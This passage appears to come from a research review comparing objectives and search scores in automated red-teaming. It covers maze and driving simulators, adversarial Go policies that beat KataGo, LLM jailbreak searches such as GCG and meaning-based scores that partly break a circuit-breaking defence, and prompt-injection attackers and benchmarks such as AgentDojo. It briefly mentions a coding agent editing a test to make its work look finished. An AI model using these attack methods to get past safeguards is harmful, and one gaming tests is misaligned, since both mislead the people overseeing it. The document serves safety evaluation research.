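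Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes in the training supply from 0.001% to 10%. They compared ordinary random sampling with two regret-seeking adversaries. The simpler adversary, PLR, stores the sampled mazes with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of its stored mazes. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. Each adversary used either exact regret or an estimate based on the best return the agent had ever achieved in that maze.

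After training, the researchers tested every agent on 256 distinguishing mazes. Agents trained with random sampling learned the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10% of the supply in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-seeking method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was generally the weakest regret-seeking method.

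These agents were learning throughout, so their final scores reflect both what the adversary found and what the agent learned from it. For red-teaming, the more relevant measurement is how often the adversary picked distinguishing mazes. With one exception, the regret-seekers picked them more often than they occurred in the supply. Another experiment, in the dish maze, separates finding from learning. The dish normally appeared in six layers of the agent's visual input and the cheese in only one, which made the dish more conspicuous. Changing the number of layers strongly affected whether randomly trained agents learned the wrong goal, but hardly affected how often the adversaries found the distinguishing mazes.

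When the share of distinguishing mazes was exactly zero, the adversaries in the main experiments had none to find. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese created its own distinguishing mazes and still trained agents successfully. The range of situations an attacker could build therefore mattered as much as its reward. Good average results still hid some failures. In a test that put the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, some otherwise robust agents failed to fetch it from certain positions.

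The exception was the keys-and-chests maze with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling. Where chests are scarce, an agent that wastes its time on keys is unlikely to have a very good run, so its best return so far may be well below the best possible. Suppose the best possible return in a maze is 2.8, the agent averages 2.0 and its best run earned 2.1. The true regret is 0.8, but the estimate is 0.1, and the adversary discards the maze that would have exposed the problem. ACCEL's flexibility made this worse, because it filled its store with copies of mazes that the estimate had overrated relative to mazes like this one.

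Exact regret avoided this problem, but computing it was feasible only on a small grid. To find the best return in a single keys-and-chests maze, the researchers' program compared 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect items.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the cleanest change of reward in an appendix, where they kept the same adversaries but rewarded them for low agent return instead of estimated regret. In the corner maze, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's store had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The adversaries rewarded for regret had quickly discarded such mazes. Agents trained against the return-minimising adversaries failed to learn even the ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward.

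### Finding one failure or measuring them all

A harm objective in a simulator is often a yes-or-no event such as a crash, and a well-trained agent may crash so rarely that a search has no failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for such events in two simulations. In one, an agent drives around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body that has to stay standing. The median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 attempts.

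Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from weaker agents. Early in training, an agent fails often, and in ways that tend to resemble its later failures. They trained a predictor on those early failures to estimate how likely the agent was to fail from any starting situation. The attacker then drew a batch of ordinary situations, ran the finished agent in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

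In the median case, the attacker found a driving crash after 5 episodes, while random testing needed about 1,000. To find a fall by the humanoid, the attacker needed 33 episodes and random testing needed 110,000. The median speed-up across five agents was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The humanoid had trained for 300,000 episodes, and even 300,000 episodes of random testing would have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

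A third attacker replayed every situation in which the agent had failed during training. This took little compute and often worked well, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those particular situations while still having the underlying weakness. Test suites made of past failures can miss weaknesses for the same reason.

Corso and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Uesato and colleagues show how much the choice of goal affects coverage. If the failure predictor were perfect, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly in the single most dangerous situation, so an attacker rewarded for speed has no reason to look anywhere else.

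To estimate the probability of failure, the attacker still favours dangerous situations, but it chooses them at random with known probabilities and corrects for the bias afterwards. The estimate is (1/n) Σ WC, the average of W times C over n runs, where C is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and W is the probability that the situation occurs normally divided by the probability that the attacker chooses it. If the attacker picks one kind of track 50 times as often as it normally occurs, each crash there counts as one-fiftieth of a crash.

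This method needed 750 driving runs to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000. Uesato and colleagues take this as evidence of good coverage, because a kind of failure that the attacker almost never found would carry a huge weight when it did appear, making the estimates vary widely. They could check the estimates against reference rates from 5 million random driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs, which are practical only in a simulator.

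This approach depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier versions. If the predictor wrongly rates a new kind of failure as safe, a short test will probably miss it and underestimate the risk. Random testing can still be worse. In a comparison of 50 humanoid agents, 36 had not failed once by the end of random testing, so it could not rank them. The guided estimates quickly eliminated the weakest agents and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

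### Beating a Go champion by playing badly

In the board game Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so an attacker rewarded only for winning has a pure degradation objective. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such attackers against KataGo, then the strongest freely available Go program. The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training they could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

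The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and ran the same attack again. This time the attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 test games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far beyond human strength.

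In theory, a degradation objective leads to hopeless situations, but the rules of Go prevent that here. The attacker can't start with extra stones or seal off part of the board. It could still have won simply by being a better player, which would reveal no particular weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by showing that amateurs can beat the attackers that beat KataGo, so even a much weaker player could have avoided KataGo's losses.

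Every win earned the same reward, whatever the method, as every collision did at the crosswalk, and each search settled on one trick. The ring weakness was found only after somebody had repaired the passing weakness. Wang and colleagues didn't try rewarding variety, so it's uncertain whether that would have uncovered both weaknesses at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts these attacks with MADRID, which looks for a diverse set of situations in which an agent errs, without training an opponent.

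KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker, using another kind of ring, beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. A later attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

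The second defence alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but when it examined 512 positions per move, it lost 81% of games to a new attacker that had used less than 5% as much computing power. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but the ring attack still worked. The attack also works on several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

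Nearly all the reliable new attacks were versions of the ring. The exception came from an attacker that started from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned about rings. It found a way to make KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. This starting point helped the search explore, but not reliably, since the attacker that won 81% of its games started from the same early version and still ended up with a ring. So the failures an attacker finds depend on where its search begins as well as on its reward, and a developer who repairs only those failures may leave close variants open.

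### What the simulator leaves out

A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Koren and colleagues assume that pedestrians on average hold their course, so the "most likely" crash is the most likely only under that assumption. Humeniuk and colleagues use a flat, two-dimensional highway with two vehicles. Of the 24 critical scenarios defined in the international standard they follow, they study the four in which the attacker's car starts the manoeuvre. Neither simulator would produce a cyclist or a load falling off a lorry, whatever the reward.

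The simulator's rules can also create failures. KataGo's early pass was a mistake under the scoring rules it was trained on, which gave it no credit for territory where the attacker still had stones. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones as dead before counting, in which case KataGo would have won. The ring attack is more serious because human experts have learned it and used it to beat several programs without a computer's help.

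Harm is simple to measure in these studies because it has been defined beforehand as a number, such as half a metre between a car and a pedestrian or the height of a humanoid's head. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) goes further than most by letting the attacker pursue several measures together, chosen from distance to other road users, time to collision, route completion, jerkiness and difference in speed from the surrounding traffic. This attacker can therefore combine a degradation objective, such as reducing route completion, with a harm objective, such as reducing distance to other road users. Nobody has a comparable set of measurements for a coding agent that might leak a password, mislead a customer or delete the wrong folder, so an attacker targeting one has to rely on a judge that reads what the agent wrote and did.

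## Language models: keeping the harm objective and changing the search score

There is no distance that measures how close a language model came to a harmful reply, so anyone who automates an attack has to choose another search score. Several recent studies try different scores but keep the same objective, which is to make the model write something harmful or carry out a harmful instruction. They therefore show how much the score matters when the objective is fixed.

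### The same search with two scores

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) ran an established jailbreak search with two different scores. In this search, an attacker model rewrites a harmful request in several ways, then rewrites the three versions with the highest scores, and continues this way for three rounds. The score is normally a judge model's rating. Kapoor and colleagues replaced it with the probability that the target's reply becomes harmful, and left the attacker model and the structure of the search unchanged.

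A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and it usually picks one at random in proportion. The same prompt x can therefore lead to many replies, and the probability of a reply y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the harmful replies gives

H(x) = Σ P(y | x), with the sum taken over every y that a judge labels harmful.

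Suppose a model begins its reply by refusing with probability 0.7 and by helping with probability 0.3. If 5% of the replies that begin with a refusal later turn harmful, and 80% of those that begin by helping do, then H is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.28. The most likely reply is still a refusal, so a test that checks only that reply records no failure.

There are too many possible replies to add up all their probabilities, because a model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each step. Kapoor and colleagues follow at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stop after eight tokens, so a judge has at most 256 partial replies to label. They count the probability of everything they dropped as unknown. The total probability of the partial replies judged harmful is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the judge would find harm within the first eight tokens.

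Four small open models refused all 100 harmful requests in a standard set when they gave their most likely reply, but the probability of harm measured by this short look ahead was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. To check the measure, Kapoor and colleagues applied 18 well-known jailbreak templates to 30 of the requests, drew 100 replies to each combination and had a different judge grade them. Combinations with a higher probability of harm tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest probability of harm for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful replies as choosing one at random.

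The comparison of the two scores covered 120 runs on each of four models. A run succeeded if an outcome judge gave the target's reply 10 out of 10 for harm.

| Result of the paired runs | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores led to a success | 37.3% | 55.8% | 20.0% | 54.2% |
| Only the judge's rating did | 19.6% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
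| Only the probability did | 21.6% | 17.5% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Neither did | 21.6% | 18.3% | 48.3% | 25.8% |
| At least one did | 78.4% | 81.7% | 51.7% | 74.2% |

The Llama percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 102, but not out of 120, so some pairs may be missing from that column.

On Llama, the judge-guided search succeeded in 57% of runs, and adding the other search raised the total to 78%. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the two scores expose different failures. But much of this gain could be due to chance, because the attacker model writes different prompts each time it runs. If every run on Llama had the same 57% chance of success, repeating the judge-guided search once would raise the total to about 82%. The real gain from a repeat would be smaller because some requests are harder than others, but the paper doesn't report one. The table is therefore good evidence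 that running two searches finds more failures than running one, but weaker evidence that changing the score is the reason.

Neither score was clearly better. The probability had its largest advantage on the DeepSeek model, where it alone succeeded in 21 runs and the judge's rating alone succeeded in 10. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues also tried both scores in a simpler search that refines one prompt at a time. The judge's rating did better there on three of the four models, and each score again led to some successes that the other missed.

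The probability worked much less well for choosing which attack to return. On Llama, the search it guided found a successful attack in 58.3% of runs, but when the probability was also used to choose the final attack, the search returned a successful one in only 24.1%. On the DeepSeek model, the corresponding rates were 73.3% and 31.7%. The gap comes from runs in which the search found a successful attack but returned one that failed.

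Kapoor and colleagues don't test why. One likely reason is that the probability depends on the first eight tokens and a yes-or-no label, while a success requires the top grade for the reply itself. A prompt that nearly always produces a mildly harmful beginning would therefore rank above one that sometimes produces a fully harmful answer. Letting the outcome judge make the final choice restored the full 58.3%, but this was almost guaranteed because the same judge decided what counted as a success.

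### Agreeable openings and harmful meaning

Many automated attacks use a score that needs no judge, which is how likely the target is to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". This score is quick to compute, and it relies on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to comply.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) found in *AdvPrefix* that the assumption often fails. They ran 800 attacks on four models using GCG, a program that makes small changes to a prompt and keeps those that most improve the score. They labelled every reply by hand and found that about 90% of the attacks failed. As the score improved, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and off-topic replies took their place, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. Gemma-2 hardly ever refused directly, but it usually agreed and then wrote nothing useful to the attacker. Zhu and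 colleagues also forced the models to begin with the agreeable phrase, which amounts to a perfect score, and most replies were still harmless.

Their alternative still scores the opening of the reply, but it selects the openings separately for each model and each request. A good opening is one that the model is already fairly likely to write and often continues with harmful text. When GCG generated the whole prompt, this change raised the success rate from 14% to 80% on Llama-3 and from 7% to 51% on Gemma-2, with the same attack program. Zhu and colleagues used one judge both to select the openings and to grade the results, which could have inflated the improvement, though gains also appeared with three other judges.

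*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) scores the meaning of the replies instead. The attack tries to maximise E[r(y)], where y is a reply sampled from the target and r(y) is a judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that y is harmful. If the judge is well calibrated, this average equals the probability of a harmful reply. It resembles Kapoor and colleagues' H, but is estimated by sampling longer replies instead of following every likely beginning. In practice the attack uses at most four replies at each step. One is normally built from the old agreeable opening, because at first a well-trained model produces no harmful replies to guide the search.

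With this score, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 35% to 73% across 200 harmful requests. The same judge guided the search and graded the results, so some of the gain could come from replies that it misclassifies. But the improvement doesn't depend on sharing a judge, because the new score also raised success rates in an experiment that used one judge for guidance and another for grading. In that experiment, which also used a different attack program, the rate rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 54% to 84% on the larger Gemma model.

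Geisler and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breaking, which interrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The agreeable-opening score succeeded on 2% of requests and the meaning-based score on 23%. An evaluator using only the agreeable-opening score would have thought the defence almost unbreakable. The paper's headline figure of 50% comes from an easier test, which included only requests on which the meaning-based attack had already beaten the undefended model and started the search from that model's harmful replies. Agreeable openings selected with Zhu and colleagues' method reached 14% against the same defence.

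GCG uses the score both to suggest changes to the prompt and to decide which of the changed prompts to keep. A further experiment separated these two uses and found that most of the meaning-based score's benefit came from deciding which prompts to keep. Even when the changes were random, keeping the prompts that scored best on meaning worked much better than standard GCG.

A later comparison gives a very different picture. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, tested these scores as competitors to a method of their own. The three papers' results on Llama 3 don't agree:

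| Study | Fixed agreeable opening | Selected openings | Harmful meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 14% | 80% | not tested |
| Geisler and colleagues | 35% | 14%, with circuit breaking | 73% |
| Xiu and colleagues | 42% | 25% | 27% |

The amount of search is probably part of the explanation. Xiu and colleagues stopped every competing attack after 300 steps, while Zhu and colleagues allowed 1,000 and Geisler and colleagues 500. A smaller budget could explain the low rates of the newer scores, but not the high rate of the oldest one. The studies also used different requests and judges, and counted successes differently. Xiu and colleagues recorded a success if any reply they evaluated during the attack passed, whereas the other two studies graded the reply to the final prompt.

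Their scorer is also lenient. It rates each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. Harmfulness has a weight of 0.4, the other four have 0.15 each, and the passing mark is 0.6. By this formula, a completely harmless reply with full marks on the other four scores exactly 0.6 and passes. Xiu and colleagues report that manual spot checks agreed with the scorer. But the scorer also guides their attack, which reached 100% on Llama 3, so the attack was optimized for the same measure used to evaluate it.

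On the three other models in the same comparison, the meaning-based score did far better than the fixed opening, for example 64% against 19% on Qwen2.5. Across the studies, rewarding harmful meaning usually finds more jailbreaks than rewarding a fixed agreeable phrase. The size of the advantage depends on the budget, the requests and the judge, and it can disappear on a particular model.

### Variety, realism and new techniques

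All the scores so far reward each success separately, so a search can keep returning the same one. Testers of driving software had the same problem and responded by rewarding variety. Similar rewards exist for language models, but variety is harder to define for prompts than for the paths of cars.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker model one of 14 safety policies, such as a ban on helping with violent crime, and lets it write its own requests. A prompt succeeds only if the judge rates all five of the target's replies unsafe. To measure variety, the paper groups 1,000 successful prompts by meaning and counts the distinct topics. To measure realism, it tests how well a small language model trained on real users' prompts predicts the attacker's prompts, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance.

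They then trained the attacker on its own successful prompts and changed how they chose the training examples. The target was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training of the attacker | Policies with more than 10% success | Average success rate | Distinct topics | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Successful prompts, chosen at random | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
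| Random choice, plus a preference for realistic prompts | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Near-duplicates removed, plus a preference for realistic prompts | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on success alone more than doubled the success rate, but the prompts covered fewer topics and looked less like those of real users. Removing near-duplicates from the training examples almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the success rate slightly more, and it also reduced the number of topics when Hu and colleagues did so without removing near-duplicates.

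These numbers measure the variety of topics, and an attacker could cover all 346 using the same trick each time. Hu and colleagues call the share of policies with more than 10% success "coverage", but a policy can count as covered even if the attacker has found only one of many ways to break it.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated attacker, whose attacks vary because of the choice of opponents. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to get the agent to obey them. OpenAI trained the attacker and a group of defending models against each other. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task.

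In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, no single strategy was enough, and the attacker learned to probe each defender for its weaknesses. After one training run against nine fixed defenders, Wallace and colleagues tried the attacks the attacker had found for each defender on the other eight, and many failed.

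This approach doesn't require anyone to define what makes two attacks different, but it misses any weakness that a strategy already in use can exploit equally well, because the attacker gains nothing by finding a second strategy. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the attacks by reading them, which makes it hard to compare with the variety of other attackers' output. In a set of scenarios from a public contest, the trained attacker succeeded more often than human red-teamers had, though according to the paper, people may still find kinds of attack that the trained attacker would not.

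A published list of techniques makes such comparisons possible. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses one that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the hidden text, for instance by claiming authority, imitating an error message or switching language. The list contains six classes, 34 techniques and 132 finer varieties. For each scenario, the program writes one attack for every variety and then reworks the ones that fail. The paper compares this sweep with a search that only refines a strong human-written attack. Each method had up to 529 attempts per scenario against the same model, Qwen3.6-35B.

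The refining search broke 67.0% of scenarios and the sweep 42.9%, but the refining search succeeded with 20 of the 34 techniques and the sweep with 31. An evaluator would prefer the refining search for learning how easily the agent breaks, and the sweep for learning how many kinds of weakness it has. The strongest competing attacker, trained only for success, broke 84.1% of scenarios with an equal computing budget. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

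A program that works through a list of techniques will do well when its variety is measured with the same list. To guard against this, Damianakis and Psounis labelled every attacker's successes from the text alone, ignoring which technique the program had intended, and compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, the sweep covered about 23 techniques on average and the best competitor about 20, a much smaller lead than in the raw counts. They also measured textual difference without using the list. By that measure, the sweep led only in scenarios that the standard attack had failed to break, and a competitor matched or beat it over all scenarios. The sweep does find more varied attacks, but the raw count of 31 exaggerates its advantage.

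The clearest sign that a general search can miss failures is a Google test cited by Damianakis and Psounis. An attacker that could use any technique had 150 attempts per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the model resisted the attacks in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one kind of technique, disguising the hidden text as a separate turn in the conversation, the model resisted the attacks in only 36%.

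This could not happen with a perfect search, because the unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique and broken at least as many scenarios. It must instead have used many of its attempts on less effective techniques. The 60% therefore partly reflected how the attacker divided its effort, and an evaluator who had stopped there would have overestimated the model's resistance.

Gaps like this can carry over into the next model because developers train models on the attacks they find. Damianakis and Psounis describe a study in which researchers added attacks to a model's safety training, but most of the attacks followed just two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

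### How judge errors become blind spots

A judge's mistakes distort the reported failure rate of any test, but in a search they also affect what the attacker tries next.

Zhu and colleagues checked three widely used judges against 800 hand-labelled replies. On Gemma-2, about 10% of the attacks had really succeeded, but the judges' estimates went as high as nearly 40%. The judges had no trouble with plain refusals, but they made mistakes on replies that agreed to help and then gave nothing harmful. When a model answered a request about planting a bomb with sarcastic advice about choosing and watering seeds, all three judges called the reply unsafe. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judges' developers had built them around older models, which mostly either refused or complied.

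A search makes false alarms more likely because it gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge flags 2% of harmless replies, and an attacker makes 100 attempts on a model that never replies harmfully. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%. A search that stops at its first success would usually end on a false alarm, and one that continues would build on the prompt that caused it. Hu and colleagues' rule that all five replies must look unsafe guards against a single misjudged reply, but not against a judge that misreads the same kind of reply every time.

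Missed harms are harder to correct than false alarms. If a judge can't recognise dangerous advice in Welsh, every Welsh attempt scores zero, so the search discards it and writes fewer like it. The saved successes end up containing no Welsh. People who reread them can remove the false alarms, but the missed harms are among the discarded attempts, which nobody rereads. Changing the search score may not fix this. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparison, one outcome judge decided success for both searches, so any harm it couldn't recognise is in the row for runs where neither succeeded. This makes it difficult to use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many failures both have missed.

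Developers try to keep a search from exploiting a judge's known weaknesses, as OpenAI did with its attacker. When the attacker attempts jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker could score highly by pasting harmful text into its prompt and asking for a translation, even though the reply would give it nothing it didn't already have. Wallace and colleagues therefore reject such attacks, along with conversations that a real user would be unlikely to have. Each filter targets a trick that somebody had already thought of. The filters can also remove real failures, since a strange-looking conversation may still expose a weakness in the model.

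For agents, a program can sometimes replace the judge. In the main benchmark that Damianakis and Psounis used, a program inspects the state of the simulated environment after the run, for example to check whether the agent sent a message containing a particular link. The program can't count sarcasm as compliance, but it checks only for the one harmful result that the scenario specifies. If the agent refuses to send the link but forwards a private document, the program records no failure.

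### Objectives that nobody compared

None of these experiments runs the same search with a different objective. Geisler and colleagues point out that their method would work with other rewards, such as one for factual errors, but they tested it only on harm. We therefore don't know whether an attacker rewarded for making a language model do its job badly would find the same prompts as one rewarded for harm.

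OpenAI's attacker comes closest to an exception. Some of its training tasks reward it for making a model break an instruction unrelated to safety, such as a formatting rule. Breaking such a rule is a failure to do the task, so these rewards resemble a degradation objective. But Wallace and colleagues train a single attacker on a mix of these tasks and harmful ones, rather than training one attacker on each kind and comparing what the two find.

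The comparison would need little new tooling, because the program that Damianakis and Psounis built already records whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction and whether it completed the user's task. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction. If a hidden text confuses the agent so badly that it abandons the user's task without obeying the instruction, the search treats the attempt as a failure and moves on. An attacker trying to degrade the agent's performance would keep that attempt and build on it.

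A lure objective would require larger changes. In all of these studies, the attacker wants a particular harmful result and writes text to bring it about. The coding agent that edits a test to make its own work look finished does so without any such text. None of these scores would lead a search towards that situation, however much variety they rewarded, because the attacker can only write a more persuasive prompt.

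## Benchmarks that measure lost performance and harm side by side

An attacker who wants to degrade a language model's performance tries to make it get a sum wrong, waste computing time, abandon a task or misreport a document. These failures are often easier to judge than harmful outputs, because many of the tasks have a known answer. If the attacks that make a model perform worse also made it harmful, a single search could find both kinds of failure.

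### Wrong answers and wasted effort

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant text that would mislead these models on maths problems. Their method, CatAttack, searched for such text using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning, and then tried the results on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. An attacker model added text to each of 1,618 problems that V3 normally solved, and a judge compared V3's new answer with the known solution. With up to 20 attempts per problem, the search found 574 additions that led V3 to a wrong answer, and 114 of them appeared to mislead R1 too.

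Some of the additions changed the problem itself. When the researchers checked the R1 cases by hand, only about 60% of the problems kept their original meaning, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly. So only about half of the apparent failures were real, even though every problem had a known answer.

Rajeev and colleagues kept three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save a fifth of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong number. On 225 problems, R1's error rate was 1.5% without these sentences and 4.5% when a problem counted as an error if any of the three caused one.

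This tripling is weaker evidence than it looks, because each problem had three chances to go wrong. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt and errors are independent, three attempts without an attack would produce at least one error on about 4.4% of problems. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the real figure would be lower. The separate effects are more informative. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice raised it by 70%. The sentence about cats left it unchanged, although the paper's abstract says that sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. Later tests included DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4, and Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports that errors rose by as much as 700%, depending on the model.

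The sentences also made models write longer responses. About 16% of R1's responses grew to more than twice their original length, and about 5% to more than four times. Rajeev and colleagues cite a stronger attack, OverThink, which puts decoy problems in the material a model consults and makes it generate up to 46 times as many tokens. *BadThink* (2025) treats inflated reasoning as an attack goal in itself. A judge that checks only the final answer would miss this failure, so a degradation search needs a task return that accounts for the number of tokens generated.

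The cat study didn't record whether its attacks also made the models harmful, and a maths problem gives a model little opportunity for harm.

### Unfaithful summaries and harmful replies

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) tests for both kinds of failure with the same arrangement of attackers, targets and judges. It first tests for unfaithful answers, which contradict a source text or add things it doesn't contain. Attacker models wrote questions about 500 short passages. Two Llama 3.1 models answered unfaithfully 7.6% and 7.9% of the time when the question had a false premise, such as that the Normans came from southern France. The rates were below 4% for difficult questions without a false premise.

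These rates come from a majority vote of three judge models, and the choice of judge affected them more than the type of question did. For the larger Llama model, one judge labeled 0.15% of the answers unfaithful and another labeled nearly 19%. The majority vote also agreed poorly with GPT-4o, the reference judge, about which answers were unfaithful, scoring 0.325 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

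In a second test, six models summarised 100 Arabic texts without any attack. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, was the most faithful, with 1.2% of its summaries judged inaccurate, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4o. Limiting summaries to 50 words reduced the average inaccuracy rate from 7.2% to 5.0%, though shorter summaries also have less room for mistakes.

The third test asked for dangerous instructions. ALLaM gave harmful replies to 29% of the requests in English and 32% in Arabic, which an evaluator could not have predicted from its excellent summaries. But only one other model, Jais-70B, was given both tests, and it did worse on both, with inaccuracies in 6.8% of its summaries and harmful replies to more than 60% of the requests. Two models are too few to show whether unfaithful models also tend to be harmful. Scoring the same attacked run for both failures would be more informative.

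### One run, two scores

Researchers measure lost performance and harm side by side when they test agents against prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions for an honest user's agent to read. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reports that evaluators began to separate the user's task from the attacker's as these attacks spread to agents.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model for many later benchmarks, has four simulated environments, for office work, messaging, travel and banking. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing the tasks within each environment gives 629 test cases. After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it completed the attacker's. Neither program relies on a language model, which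 the attacker's hidden instructions might also fool.

AgentDojo defines the targeted attack success rate as the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. It sometimes also reports an untargeted attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent fails to complete the user's task. An attacker who wants to degrade the agent's performance tries to raise the untargeted rate, while one who wants to cause harm tries to raise the targeted rate.

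The two shares don't show how often the agent did both tasks or neither, but they do set limits. If u + a is greater than 1, the agent must have completed both tasks in at least u + a − 1 of the runs. If the sum is less than 1, it must have completed neither in at least 1 − u − a. Two later studies, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) and *Learning to Inject* (2026), provide examples at both extremes:

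| AgentDojo test | User's task done | Attacker's task done | Both done, at least | Neither done, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, easiest tasks | 24.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, best hand-written attack | 33.9% | 8.0% | 0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, trained attack | 64.8% | 39.6% | 4.4% | 0% |

The small Llama model usually completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, so its low attack success rate looks reassuring only without its completion rate for user tasks. Further training reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model still completed only 28% of the users' tasks.

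On Gemini, the two attacks rank in opposite order under the two objectives. The hand-written attack was better at degrading performance, preventing the user's task in 66% of runs compared with 35% for the trained attack. But the trained attack achieved the attacker's goal almost five times as often. A search for degraded performance that kept the lowest-scoring runs would have discarded the trained attack, even though it was more dangerous.

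Gemini 2.0 Flash completed more user tasks under the trained attack than with no attack, when it completed 47.4%. This comparison is less exact because attacked runs count each banking task nine times, once for each attacker task, and each messaging task five times. The model is also old. The figures still show that an attack can help the attacker without making the agent worse at the user's tasks.

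In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar split between models. Attacks lowered most models' success rate on user tasks by 10 to 25 percentage points. More capable models completed more user tasks under attack, but also more attacker tasks. Their higher success on user tasks is partly to be expected, since a model that can't do a task without an attack will rarely do it under one.

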